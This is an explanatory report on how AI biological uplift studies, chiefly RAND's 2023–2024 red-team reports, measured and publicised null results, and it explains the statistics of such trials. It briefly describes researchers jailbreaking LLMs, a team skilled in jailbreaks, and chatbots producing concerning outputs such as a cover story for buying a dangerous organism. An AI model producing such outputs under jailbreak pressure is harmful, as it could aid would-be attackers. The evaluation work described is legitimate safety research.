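# How null and weak results of AI biological uplift studies were reported

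## What an uplift study measures and how to read a null result

An uplift study is an experiment that tests whether people do better at a dangerous task when they have an AI model to help them. It compares them with similar people who work without the model, usually with an internet connection and a search engine, and the improvement is called the uplift. Biological uplift studies are motivated by the worry that a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could help someone with bad intentions and little training to build a biological weapon. Showing that an LLM can answer hard biology questions is fairly easy, but finding out whether the answers help a person who already has Google, textbooks and published papers takes an experiment with people.

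AI companies and governments use the results of uplift studies to help decide how to release a model and with what safeguards. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers with experience running such experiments, in biology and other fields. The studies they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000. The paper calls "human uplift study" a misnomer because some of these experiments find no improvement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for the field, similarly notes that "uplift" implies a gain, although a treatment effect can be positive, zero or negative.

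A null result means that researchers found no statistically significant difference in a comparison. People often report it as "no uplift", which is a much stronger claim.

### How the experiment works

Uplift studies use a design from medicine, the randomised controlled trial. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to a control arm, which can use only the internet, or a treatment arm, which can also use an LLM. Both arms work on the same tasks, graders score the results, and the researchers compare the arms' average scores or success rates.

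Random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference between the arms to the AI. If participants could choose, the keenest or most computer-literate might all pick the LLM, and the effect of their motivation or skill would be mistaken for an effect of the LLM. Random assignment spreads such people evenly across the arms only on average, so in a small study one arm can still end up with the better participants by chance. Most of the statistics below are meant to account for this.

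Graders who expect AI to help may also bias a result by marking AI-assisted work more generously. Careful studies therefore use blinded scoring, in which graders do not know which arm a piece of work came from. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) took extensive steps to blind the scoring in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a laboratory trial with 153 novices run by the research organisation Active Site. Each participant had a code and a pseudonym. Two couriers with no part in the assessment collected the samples, and the team mixed both arms' samples into batches so that assessors could not guess the arm from the order of arrival.

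Participants cannot be blinded, because they know whether they are using a chatbot and no placebo for one exists. People in the treatment arm may therefore behave differently because they expect the AI to help. According to Paskov and colleagues, researchers can treat this behaviour either as a distortion to minimise or as part of how people really use AI.

If participants in the control arm get help from AI, the gap between the arms will tend to shrink, and a useful model will look less useful than it is. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, warns that control participants may see AI-written text in their search results or turn to a chatbot after hours. Hong and colleagues blocked LLM tools on the devices and on the network for this reason.

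An uplift figure also depends on what the control arm could use. Some studies allow only basic internet search, while others provide human experts or other software. A model could add a good deal to basic search but nothing to experts or other software.

### Information, plans, laboratory work and attacks

Researchers cannot stage a biological attack, so uplift studies measure some activity that an attacker would have to complete first. The studies differ a lot in how close that activity is to an attack.

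The easiest outcome to test is whether people find correct information. Participants answer set questions and experts mark the answers, as in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). The next step towards a real attack is a written plan, in which participants combine information into a course of action and experts judge whether it could work. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) measured the quality of such plans in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* for RAND, an American non-profit research institute. After that comes laboratory work with real equipment and samples that pass or fail a test, which Hong and colleagues measured. The last outcome is a real attack, for which the only evidence is the historical record. Walsh (2024) noted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that as of March 2024 there were no reported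 cases of biological misuse involving AI.

A result on one of these outcomes does not establish the result on the next, because each stage requires something the previous one did not. A person can have every fact right and still write a plan whose parts do not fit together. Someone with a sound plan may still lack equipment or the tacit knowledge of laboratory work, which is skill that people learn by doing and can hardly put into words. An attack takes intent, materials and secrecy as well as competent laboratory work.

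Neither a positive nor a null result on written plans shows how much an LLM changes the overall danger. An LLM might help people find information and still leave the danger much as it was, if a lack of information was not what held attackers back. OpenAI leaned towards this view in 2024, when it concluded that dangerous information was already fairly easy to find online and that laboratory access and expertise were more likely to be the bottleneck. A null result is also poor evidence that an LLM would be useless in the laboratory, because a planning exercise doesn't test whether it can help a novice who describes a failed experiment and asks what went wrong.

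Two trials of 2025 models show how widely results at a computer and in the laboratory can differ. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, and those with LLMs were about four times as accurate as those without. Hong and colleagues, whose participants had several of the same models, found no significant difference between novices with and without LLMs in how many completed the core laboratory work. The trials also differed in their participants, tasks and length, so the different outcome measures may not fully explain the contrast. But it does show that nobody could have predicted the second result from the first.

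Even a study of one outcome covers only part of it. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that researchers have to narrow a misuse scenario to a particular pathway before they can study it, and that finding no uplift on that pathway does not rule out uplift on others. Walsh made a similar objection to both studies of January 2024. RAND tested writing plans and OpenAI tested finding information, and Walsh thought the conclusions of both may have been broader than what they tested.

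According to *Principles and Guidelines*, a well-scoped claim names the people and the task, the kind of AI access, the size of the change with its uncertainty, what the control arm had, and the period of the study. A claim like "AI gives no uplift" omits nearly all of these.

### The statistics, with bicycles

Suppose 50 people who have never repaired a bicycle each get one with the same faults. Half of them, chosen at random, get a repair manual, and the other half get the manual and can phone an experienced mechanic. An inspector who does not know who could phone the mechanic scores each bicycle from 0 to 100. The manual group averages 60 points and the telephone group 66. The standard deviation, a measure of how far individual scores typically lie from the average, is 20 points in both groups. These numbers are invented, and the figures below are calculated from them with standard formulas.

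The effect size is how large the difference is. Here it is 6 points, a ratio of 1.1 (66 divided by 60), or 0.3 standard deviations. These describe the same result but leave different impressions. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends the ratio because it allows comparison between tasks with different scales. But the ratio hides the starting point, since a ratio of 3 can mean a rise from 1% to 3% or from 30% to 90%. If nobody in the control arm succeeds, the ratio has no finite value.

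The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the telephone had no effect. In the example it is 0.29, so if the mechanic were useless, about 29 in 100 such trials would still produce a gap of 6 points or more in one direction or the other, through luck in who landed in which group. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so this one is not. Some use a one-sided test, which counts only differences in favour of the treatment and here halves the p-value to about 0.15.

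A high p-value, such as 0.29, means that the data would be unsurprising if the mechanic had no effect. The data might be just as unsurprising if the mechanic had a fairly large effect. A p-value of 0.29 does not mean there is a 29% chance that the mechanic is useless. *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) explains that the calculation assumes the mechanic is useless, so it cannot measure how likely that is.

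The confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, shows whether that is so. In the example, the usual 95% interval runs from about −5 to +17 points, so the mechanic may have got in the way a little or may have improved the repairs by more than a quarter. When an interval for a difference includes zero, the result is not significant at the matching threshold. For a ratio, "no effect" is 1, and Zhang and colleagues' estimate of 4.16 has an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, well above 1. Some studies instead report a credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart, which combines the data with prior assumptions about which effects are plausible. If those assumptions are sound, readers may take it directly as a range that holds the true effect with, say, 95% probability.

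Statistical power is the chance that a study finds a significant result when a true effect of a given size exists. If the mechanic really adds 6 points, this trial's power is about 18%, so more than four out of five such trials would miss the effect. For a true effect of 10 points, the power is only about 41%. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study would find with a stated power. For this trial, it is about 16 points at the usual 80% power. The researchers would need about 175 people in each arm to lower it to 6 points.

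Significance therefore depends heavily on the number of participants. With 200 people per arm, the same averages of 60 and 66 would give a p-value of 0.003 and an interval from 2 to 10 points. Walsh wrote that the score differences in the RAND and OpenAI studies could have been significant with many more participants.

Running many tests makes it more likely that at least one will be significant by luck. Suppose the inspector separately scores the brakes, the gears and eight other parts, and the researchers test each one. If the mechanic is useless and the ten tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, lowering it here from 0.05 to 0.005. This also reduces the power of each test. Assuming the same spread of scores, the minimum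 detectable effect for each part rises from about 16 points to more than 21.

Researchers disagree about how strict the statistical tests in uplift studies should be. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that strict corrections can hide real risks, and that in safety work a missed danger does more harm than a false alarm. They want researchers to report corrected and uncorrected p-values side by side. *Principles and Guidelines* instead sets a threshold of 0.005 for any novel claim about AI's impact, arguing that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. That threshold is reasonable for the claim that AI helps, but it also makes a result of "no significant difference" more likely, which could lead people to underestimate the risk if they read that result as reassurance.

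### Three findings with the same name

Imagine three more trials of the telephone mechanic, again with a standard deviation of 20 points. Before any trial began, the workshop that paid for them decided that an improvement of less than 10 points would not be worth the mechanic's cost.

| Trial | People per arm | Difference (points) | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large trial, tiny difference | 400 | +1 | −2 to +4 | 0.48 |
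| Small trial, tiny difference | 25 | +1 | −10 to +12 | 0.86 |
| Small trial, sizeable difference | 25 | +9 | −2 to +20 | 0.12 |

You could truthfully summarize any of the three trials as finding no statistically significant difference, but they give different evidence about the mechanic. The large trial gives good evidence that the mechanic has no important effect, because its whole interval lies far below 10 points. The small trial with the tiny difference gives little evidence either way, so the mechanic might be well worth the money or might do real damage. In the small trial with the sizeable difference, most of the interval lies above zero and the best estimate is 9 points, which is weak evidence that the mechanic helps, perhaps by a lot. It would be wrong to report that result as "no effect", though "the mechanic helps" would be too confident.

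A high p-value is not strong evidence of no effect. The highest p-value among these trials, 0.86, came from the trial the workshop learned least from, while the trial with 800 people had a lower one.

*Statistical significance and its critics* quotes a statisticians' slogan from the title of a paper by Altman and Bland: "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence." The large trial is evidence that there is no effect big enough to matter, but the other two don't provide conclusive evidence either way.

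Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, read the discussion sections of 599 articles that mentioned a non-significant finding, drawn from ten psychology journals. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles treated the finding as showing no effect, and that only 4% to 8% explicitly said the study might have missed a real one. Their count is strict, since it includes soft phrases such as "the groups were similar". Halsey puts the share of scientific papers with this error at around half. On either figure, a journalist or official who reports a null result as "no effect" is often only repeating what the researchers wrote.

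### Saying beforehand how large an effect would matter

The large bicycle trial counts as evidence of no important effect only because the workshop had set its 10-point threshold in advance. If it had set the threshold at 3 points, the same interval of −2 to +4 would have been inconclusive. If it had set no threshold, anyone could have looked at the interval afterwards and called 4 points trivial or alarming, whichever suited them.

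Halsey describes a formal version of this reasoning, the equivalence test, with a made-up study of whether the heart rate of red deer differs between walking and rutting. The researcher decides in advance that a difference of less than 10 beats a minute has no biological meaning. An ordinary test gives a p-value of 0.245, which many would report as "no difference". The equivalence test instead checks whether the data can rule out both a difference above +10 beats and one below −10. In one version of the example, the p-values for these two checks are 0.003 and 0.01, so the researcher may conclude that any difference is too small to matter. In another version, they are 0.003 and 0.437. The data then cannot rule out a meaningful difference in one direction, and the researcher can conclude only that the study needs a larger sample.

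In an uplift study, the upper end of the interval matters most, because the concern is that AI helps too much. To report a reassuring result, researchers need a threshold of concern, meaning the performance level or effect size that would call for action, and an interval that stays below it. The threshold is the more difficult of the two to establish. None of the psychology articles that Murphy and colleagues examined had specified a smallest effect of interest, and choosing one is harder in biosecurity than in most of psychology. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it was not yet clear what level of increased access to information would be dangerous.

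Vaccaro and colleagues propose that researchers choose a sample size that gives 95% power to detect the smallest effect of safety concern, and they give a fivefold improvement as an example of such an effect. They do not derive the figure, and it cannot suit every measure, because a fivefold improvement is impossible where the control arm already averages 60 points out of 100. *STREAM (ChemBio)* is less demanding. It asks that reports make clear what an uplift experiment does and does not have the power to detect, which would at least let readers tell a large trial from a small one.

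*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory (2025)* reports that, after trying out a laboratory protocol on volunteers, its research team concluded that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies". The team believes that nobody currently faces a go/no-go decision that depends on one unambiguous answer, and that researchers would learn more by describing how AI changes what people do. This is sensible advice for small laboratory studies, which cannot achieve adequate statistical power. The premise that nobody faces such a decision is less convincing, because AI developers have publicly committed to risk thresholds that depend on evaluations, and someone at the company has to decide whether a model has crossed one.

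### January 2024

The two studies that made these questions pressing appeared within a week of each other. RAND published the final report by Mouton and colleagues on 25 January 2024 and announced it the same day in a newsletter item, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024). OpenAI published its study of GPT-4, then its leading model, on 31 January. Neither study found a statistically significant difference between people with an LLM and people with the internet alone. RAND's result became known as "no uplift" and OpenAI's as "mild uplift".

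## RAND's interim report of October 2023 and the warnings it produced

RAND published a first report on its experiment on 16 October 2023, three months before the final one, when it did not yet have a comparison between the arms. Mouton and colleagues gave both reports the same title and changed only the subtitle, from *A Red-Team Approach* to *Results of a Red-Team Study*, so the two are easy to confuse. The October report explained how the researchers planned to measure uplift and described some troubling answers that LLMs had given so far. Most of the coverage was about those answers.

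### What RAND published

A red team plays an attacker to find weaknesses. RAND's red teams were small groups of researchers posing as terrorists and similar actors, and each had to write a plan for a biological attack in a fictional scenario. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had an LLM. Experts were to score all the plans, but RAND published no scores in October, so readers saw only what some of the LLMs had written.

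The examples came from two scenarios. In one, an LLM discussed which agents might cause a pandemic and what practical obstacles an attacker would face. It refused at first, and the researchers had to use a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's guardrails. In the other scenario, about a toxin, an LLM compared methods of attack and wrote a cover story for someone who wanted to buy a dangerous organism.

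RAND hedged these findings clearly. In the abstract, Mouton and colleagues wrote that AI can generate concerning text but that "the operational impact is a subject for future research". RAND's *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023), a newsletter item published the next day, says in consecutive sentences that LLMs can produce concerning outputs and that it "remains to be seen" whether they pose a new level of threat beyond the harmful information already online. Fischer-Lauder's *How AI Could Help Plan and Execute a Biological Attack* (2023), an article for the online magazine Impakter, quoted the report's further caveat that the researchers did not yet have "a full understanding of the real-world operational impact".

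Uplift more or less means a threat beyond what is already online, so the researchers were telling readers that they had not yet measured any uplift.

Other parts of the report were less cautious. Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*, which reproduces RAND's summary, includes the suggestion that attacks like those that failed in the past for lack of information might succeed once AI tools can supply it. According to Fischer-Lauder, the researchers also called the need for rigorous testing of models "unequivocal" and urged AI companies to limit chatbots' ability to have such conversations. Both recommendations make sense as precautions while the size of the risk is unknown, but a reader who learns that companies should limit these conversations will probably assume that someone has found them dangerous.

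### How the press told it

Two weeks after RAND's report appeared, on 30 October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that, as Mouton and colleagues describe it, required companies to test their most advanced AI tools to ensure that nobody could use them to produce biological or nuclear weapons. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*, published that November, reported that some US officials and leading AI companies were increasingly worried about LLMs and biological weapons, and that Vice President Kamala Harris had just warned of "AI-formulated bioweapons" in a speech. RAND's report probably came too late to influence the order much, but its examples matched fears people already had.

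The Guardian's headline was that chatbots could help plan bioweapon attacks, which is close to the researchers' own statement that LLMs had offered "guidance that could assist in the planning and execution of a biological attack". The headline was accurate about what is possible, but it was a weak claim, because a search engine or a university library could help plan an attack too. Readers needed to know whether a chatbot could help more than those, and RAND had said that this was still an open question. A headline has little room for that caveat, and without it "could help" sounds like a measured effect.

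Dark Reading, a cybersecurity news site, wrote of "in-depth, accurate instructions", which is much harder to reconcile with the report. According to Fischer-Lauder, the researchers stressed that the LLMs had not given explicit instructions for making biological weapons. The report's phrase, "guidance that could assist", is much vaguer than "instructions". The October report also had no expert scores to support the word "accurate".

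Smaller outlets also introduced errors. A short notice on IET EngX, a website of the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, warned that chatbots could give advice on concealing the true purpose of buying several pandemic agents. RAND's newsletter had described two separate scenarios, with the cover story in one about a toxin and the pandemic agents in the other. The notice had apparently merged them into a scenario more frightening than either.

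Fischer-Lauder kept nearly all of RAND's hedges, including the point that the final report would have to settle whether chatbots made an attack more likely or only repeated information that was already accessible. But the hedges come near the end of the article, long after the headline and the examples. Fischer-Lauder also recalls Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose attempt to use a biological agent in the 1990s failed, and asks what would have happened if the cult had had a chatbot. The article then presents RAND's toxin scenario as a test of this, although a conversation with an LLM cannot answer a question about uplift.

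Later reference material has also moved the hedges to the end. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, lists five key points from the October report. The first is that LLMs "provided actionable planning guidance", a stronger phrase than the "concerning text" of RAND's abstract. The fifth is that the real-world impact remains an open question.

RAND bears some responsibility for these warnings, even though its wording was careful. The report consisted mainly of a research method and some startling examples, and only the examples were newsworthy. Journalists would have had little to report if RAND had published the method alone, and an actual result to report if it had waited for the scores. RAND had reasons to publish early, since governments were writing rules at the time and other researchers could comment on the design. But it could have foreseen that the examples would be repeated more widely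 than the caveats.

### The objection about laboratory work

Some critics thought the warnings missed the difficult part of making a biological weapon. On 2 November 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote on X that an LLM might save someone a bit of time compared with a search engine, and asked, "do you know how to do the hard lab work that's required?" The news site DailyAI wrote that LeCun had accused RAND's report of oversimplifying what it takes to make a bioweapon. The words it quotes do not mention RAND, so the post may have been about the general alarm of that autumn.

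Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, made a similar argument in a written statement to a US Senate forum. Mouton and colleagues cite it in their final report and explain it by saying that planning how to win an Olympic medal is very different from winning one. They also quote a separate objection from Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, that "this is stuff that you can literally Google and find online". Raji's point is that an LLM may add nothing to the information people already have, while LeCun and Ng were saying that even new information might not get an attacker very far.

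The researchers largely accepted the point about laboratory work. In the final report, Mouton and colleagues say their method covers only the planning of an attack and leaves out its execution, including the laboratory work, which they expect to be harder than the planning. The October caveat about operational impact also referred to attack planning. But the phrase journalists quoted most readily was about guidance for the "planning and execution" of an attack. The exercise involved no execution, so LeCun's objection is fair when applied to that phrase, whether or not he had it in mind.

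LeCun's objection establishes that an alarming text about planning is several steps away from a weapon, but not that LLMs are harmless. He offered no measurement either, and attackers differ in what they lack. Someone with years of laboratory training but no idea how to plan an attack might gain a lot from a good planner.

DailyAI later wrote that RAND's final report had "confirmed LeCun's assessment". The report could support only the first half of LeCun's post, that an LLM adds little to a search engine, because no team did the laboratory work needed to confirm the second half.

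### "Unfortunate outputs"

In January 2024 Mouton and colleagues, who now had the teams' scores, returned to the LLMs' answers. They described four answers that they judged among the more problematic in the chat logs as "unfortunate outputs", meaning potentially problematic or inappropriate material. They reserved "harmful" for outputs that could substantially increase the risk from a malicious actor, and found none when they compared the answers with information available online.

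At least one of the four outputs was not new. The cover story that Fischer-Lauder had quoted in October appears in the final report in the same words, dated 18 August 2023. The final report also prints the prompt, in which a team member asked the LLM for a convincing cover story. In October the answer was presented as an example of guidance that could assist an attack, but in January the final report described it as an unfortunate output that generally mirrored what was on the internet. By then, Mouton and colleagues were also calling the October publication their "original methodology document", although RAND had introduced it as a preliminary study with initial findings.

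The new label was better supported than the old warnings, but the support was uneven. For most of the four answers, the researchers pointed to similar material in public sources, such as a government health agency's web pages. For one, which gave simple instructions for a laboratory task, they wrote that detailed protocols were available online and in academic journals, but their footnote cites only the results of a Google Scholar search.

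Even if an LLM's answer perfectly matched a public web page, the LLM could still help by finding the information faster or explaining it to someone who would not have understood the original. One team told the researchers that its model "just saves time" and offered nothing that was not in the literature. Determining whether saving time leads to a better plan requires comparing plans made with and without an LLM.

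In their key findings, Mouton and colleagues nevertheless treat the resemblance as a sign that LLMs do not substantially increase the risks of attack planning. This reasoning has the same weakness as the October headlines, which inferred a danger from a few bad answers of the same kind. The researchers' comparison between teams is better evidence, though it has limits.

### Why an example cannot measure uplift

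To calculate uplift, researchers need one score with the LLM and one without, and a chat excerpt provides neither. Suppose, hypothetically, that a team with an LLM writes a plan that scores 4 out of 9. If similar teams with only the internet also average 4, the LLM has added nothing, but if they average 2, it has doubled the score. The chat log could be identical in both cases.

The bicycle trial has the same problem. The workshop could not learn how many points the telephone adds from a recording of the mechanic giving excellent advice, because the same advice might be in the manual. The AI company Anthropic makes this argument about its own models. It writes that researchers need to measure an AI's usefulness against the most easily accessible alternative, in this case the internet.

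Researchers also choose excerpts because they are alarming. The four in RAND's final report came from weeks of conversations, in which one of the two LLMs refused many detailed questions. They show roughly how alarming an answer could be, but not how often a user would get one like that. They may also be wrong. In one, according to Mouton and colleagues, the LLM recommended unsuitable equipment, apparently because it had confused two kinds of technology. A user who needed the LLM's help might well have missed the error.

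Users can also misjudge how much an LLM has helped them. One team was encouraged when its LLM helped it find a dangerous toxin, but Mouton and colleagues note that Wikipedia and various public health websites discuss the same toxin. Another team reported getting the information it needed from its LLM, but the experts gave its plan the lowest score of the twelve main teams. If RAND had published only that team's chats and comments, the AI assistance would have looked successful.

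Excerpts are still good evidence for some claims. A single example proves that an LLM can produce a certain kind of text, or that a jailbreak can get past its guardrails, and a company that wants to repair those guardrails needs to see the examples. Mouton and colleagues describe their aim as moving from "anecdotal evaluations", in which researchers identify problematic outputs, to systematic ones that quantify the risk. By that standard, the examples in the October report were anecdotes from a systematic study whose results had not yet been published.

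Anecdotes of this kind have remained popular. By the summer of 2026, the New York Times had published a story (also on the MIT Media Lab's website) about conversations in which chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave alarming answers about biological attacks. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, had given the newspaper these conversations but withheld others he considered too dangerous. Alexe (2026), in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, wrote that the story raised acute concern that chatbots may lower long-standing barriers to attacks. Chatbots may well lower them, since LLMs have improved enormously since the summer of 2023. But Esvelt's conversations had no control arm, unlike the trial in which Zhang and colleagues found a large uplift on computer-based tasks.

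## RAND's final report of January 2024: twelve teams and no significant difference

RAND's final report compared teams that had an LLM with teams that had only the internet, a comparison the October examples lacked. Mouton and colleagues now had expert scores for every plan, so they could calculate an uplift. On average, teams with an LLM wrote slightly worse plans, by 0.22 points on a 9-point scale, and the difference was far from statistically significant. But the main comparison had only twelve teams, too few to detect a moderate benefit reliably, and one of the two LLMs refused to answer many questions.

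### The teams and their task

Forty-five researchers played the attackers in teams of three, 27 of them from RAND and 18 from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consulting firm. RAND suggested that each of the twelve teams in the main comparison include a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone who knew LLMs well. All the teams had relevant research experience, though not every member knew much about bioterrorism, so the results may not apply to novices.

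RAND wrote four fictional scenarios about a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction with political allies, and a private military company. Three teams worked on each scenario. One had only the internet, one also had an LLM that RAND calls LLM A, and one had the internet and a different model, LLM B. This put four teams in the control arm and eight in the treatment arm. Each team had seven weeks, and no member could spend more than 80 hours on the work. Every team also received a two-page guide to AI assistants, which included advice on jailbreaking them.

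No team had an LLM without the internet. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), a review of the evidence, points out that the study therefore cannot show how well people would do with an LLM alone. That matters little for uplift, since a real attacker would have the internet too.

Mouton and colleagues tested models available in the summer of 2023 but did not name them, so that readers would not draw conclusions about the danger of any particular model. Walsh criticised this because it prevents anyone from relating the results to the models' characteristics. The omission has also caused at least one error, in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), which says that the study assessed GPT-4. RAND's report does not say this.

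### How the experts scored the plans

Four biology experts and four security experts scored each plan's feasibility in their own field from 1 to 9. RAND labelled scores of 1 to 3 "untenable", 4 to 6 "problematic" and 7 to 9 "satisfactory". The descriptions of the scores are not perfectly ordered, because a plan with a 6 needs "minimal adjustment" but a plan with a 7 needs "moderate adaptation". This probably did not affect the results, since every plan averaged below 6 in both fields.

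The experts used the Delphi method to reach a group judgement. They scored the plans separately and then met for two days. For each plan, the expert with the lowest score explained their score first, the expert with the highest score replied, and the others added anything those two had missed. Everyone then submitted a final score. The discussions lowered scores by more than half a point on average, over twice the eventual difference between the arms. A shift that affects all plans equally does not bias the comparison, but its size shows roughly how precise such scores are.

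The report does not mention blinding the experts to which teams had an LLM. Half of the experts came from RAND or Gryphon Scientific, the organisations that supplied the participants. Any bias in favour of AI-assisted work would have been a more serious problem if the LLM teams had scored higher.

RAND combined the two fields into a viability score, the geometric mean of the biological score *B* and the operational score *O*:

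viability = √(*B* × *O*)

Viability is the geometric mean of a plan's two scores, which penalises unbalanced plans because an attack needs both parts to work. A plan with a 4 and a 9 gets √36, or 6.0, where an ordinary average would give 6.5. Mouton and colleagues regard a plan with two 3s (viability 3.0) as more worrying than one with a 5 and a 1 (viability 2.2).

This is a sensible way to rate a plan, but it can hide an effect limited to one field. In the third scenario, the team with LLM A scored 4.50 for operations, compared with 3.00 for the team with only the internet. But the LLM A team scored 1.25 for biology, so its viability score was 2.37, compared with 3.57 for the internet-only team.

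### The results

These are the viability scores of the twelve main teams:

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight LLM teams averaged 3.30 and the four internet-only teams 3.52. RAND reported a p-value of 0.64 for this difference. The teams with LLM A did a little better than the internet-only teams and the teams with LLM B did worse, but neither difference was significant.

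RAND also compared the two fields separately. The table shows how much higher or lower the LLM teams scored than the internet-only teams, with p-values in brackets.

| Score | LLM A | LLM B | Both LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viability | +0.12 (0.87) | −0.56 (0.25) | −0.22 (0.64) |
| Biological feasibility | −0.50 (0.68) | −1.00 (0.22) | −0.75 (0.37) |
| Operational feasibility | +0.88 (0.14) | −0.25 (0.56) | +0.31 (0.41) |

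The result most favourable to AI is the 0.88-point advantage of the LLM A teams in operational feasibility, an increase of 29% over the control arm. Its p-value of 0.14 is the lowest in the table. Mouton and colleagues suggest that the advantage may be random variation, because the LLM teams had four chances to come out ahead, with two LLMs and two fields, and did so only once. They add that the chat logs are not conclusive evidence that the advantage came from LLM A's responses.

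Chance is a reasonable explanation, since a p-value of 0.14 is unremarkable among several comparisons. With four teams on each side, a real benefit could also easily produce a p-value like this. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published team scores runs from about −0.5 to +2.3 points, so the data are compatible with both no benefit and a very large one.

### The three extra teams

Mouton and colleagues also ran three teams outside the main comparison, all on the third scenario and all with an LLM. Two, which RAND calls crimson cells, had operational experience but knew little about biology or LLMs. Their plans came last and third from last among all fifteen. The other team, the black cell, was very experienced with LLMs and skilled at jailbreaking them but lacked biological or operational expertise. RAND added it after noticing other teams struggle to get useful help from their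 models.

The black cell got the highest score, 5.24, which Walsh notes is almost double the average of the corresponding main teams. Mouton and colleagues did not credit the LLM for this score, although it looks like evidence that a capable user can get dangerous help from one. After reading the chat logs and talking to the team, they concluded that its biology score came mainly from careful reading of academic papers. For operations, the team had not relied on the LLM or on jailbreaks for its plan's central tactics.

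The black cell's score may also be too high. The team started and finished later than the others, so only four experts scored its plan, without the formal discussion that lowered the other teams' scores. If discussion had lowered its score by half a point, to about 4.7, the black cell would have ranked second, behind the team with LLM A in the second scenario, at 5.11.

RAND's explanation is plausible, but the chat logs don't show what the same people would have written without an LLM. To find out, RAND would have needed a second team of LLM experts with access only to the internet. The crimson cells had no internet-only counterpart either. Their low scores show that an LLM did not turn people without biological training into good planners, but Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that they might have done even worse without one.

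The extra teams are more useful for showing how much teams differ. Three teams worked on the third scenario with LLM B, and their viability scores were 1.25, 3.24 and 5.24, a range of about 4 points, or about 18 times the difference between the arms. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team appeared to matter more than whether it had an LLM. This finding is tentative because there were only one or two teams of each kind, and especially because the experts scored the black cell differently. Still, large differences between teams would make any effect of the LLMs harder to see.

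### What twelve teams could detect

Descriptions of the study's size vary. Peppin and colleagues list 45 participants, while Gupta and colleagues list 15 teams alongside a p-value of 0.64 that comes from only twelve of them. Vaccaro and colleagues also list 15 teams, but their uplift ratio of 0.94 (3.30 divided by 3.52) is the result for twelve. The statistical sample is twelve teams, because the three members of each team wrote one plan together and do not count as separate observations.

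RAND did not publish confidence intervals, but the twelve scores are enough to calculate one. The calculations in this subsection are not RAND's unless attributed to RAND. They use Welch's t-test, a standard way to compare two averages when the groups may have different spreads. The test reproduces RAND's reported t-value of −0.49 and p-value of 0.64.

The standard deviation is 0.583 points among the four internet-only teams and 0.995 among the eight LLM teams. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between the averages would typically vary from one such experiment to another, is

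√(0.583²/4 + 0.995²/8) ≈ 0.457.

With so few teams, the 95% interval extends about 2.24 standard errors, or 1.03 points, on either side of the estimate, from −1.25 to +0.80. LLMs may have made plans considerably worse, or may have improved them by up to 0.8 points, 23% of the control arm's average. Comparing teams only with others on the same scenario gives a similar interval, about −1.3 to +0.9.

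The minimum detectable effect at the usual 80% power is about 1.4 points, a 40% increase in the average, from 3.5 to 4.9.

Mouton and colleagues give a more optimistic figure. They write that their sample could have detected a change of "approximately 1.0" point, but they don't state the power. That figure is almost exactly half the width of the interval, so a true effect of that size would produce a significant result only about half the time, which is a power of about 50%.

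The report also states that detecting a difference of 0.22 points would take a sample ten times as large. This too is optimistic, because with that sample the same difference would give a p-value of about 0.13. For the difference to be just significant, the standard error would have to fall from 0.457 to about 0.112. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so this would take about (0.457/0.112)², or 17, times as many teams, which is roughly 200. To have 80% power to detect a true effect of 0.22 points, the study would need about 34 times its original number of teams, or roughly 400 teams with 1,200 members.

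Few people would care about a true difference of 0.22 points, particularly one that makes attackers' plans worse. The upper end of the interval, 0.80, matters more. An average benefit of a full point lies above it and fits the data poorly. The results are stronger evidence against such a benefit than the study's low power suggests. A one-point benefit had only an even chance of producing a significant result, but the LLM teams scored below the control arm, which would be unlikely if LLMs really added a point.

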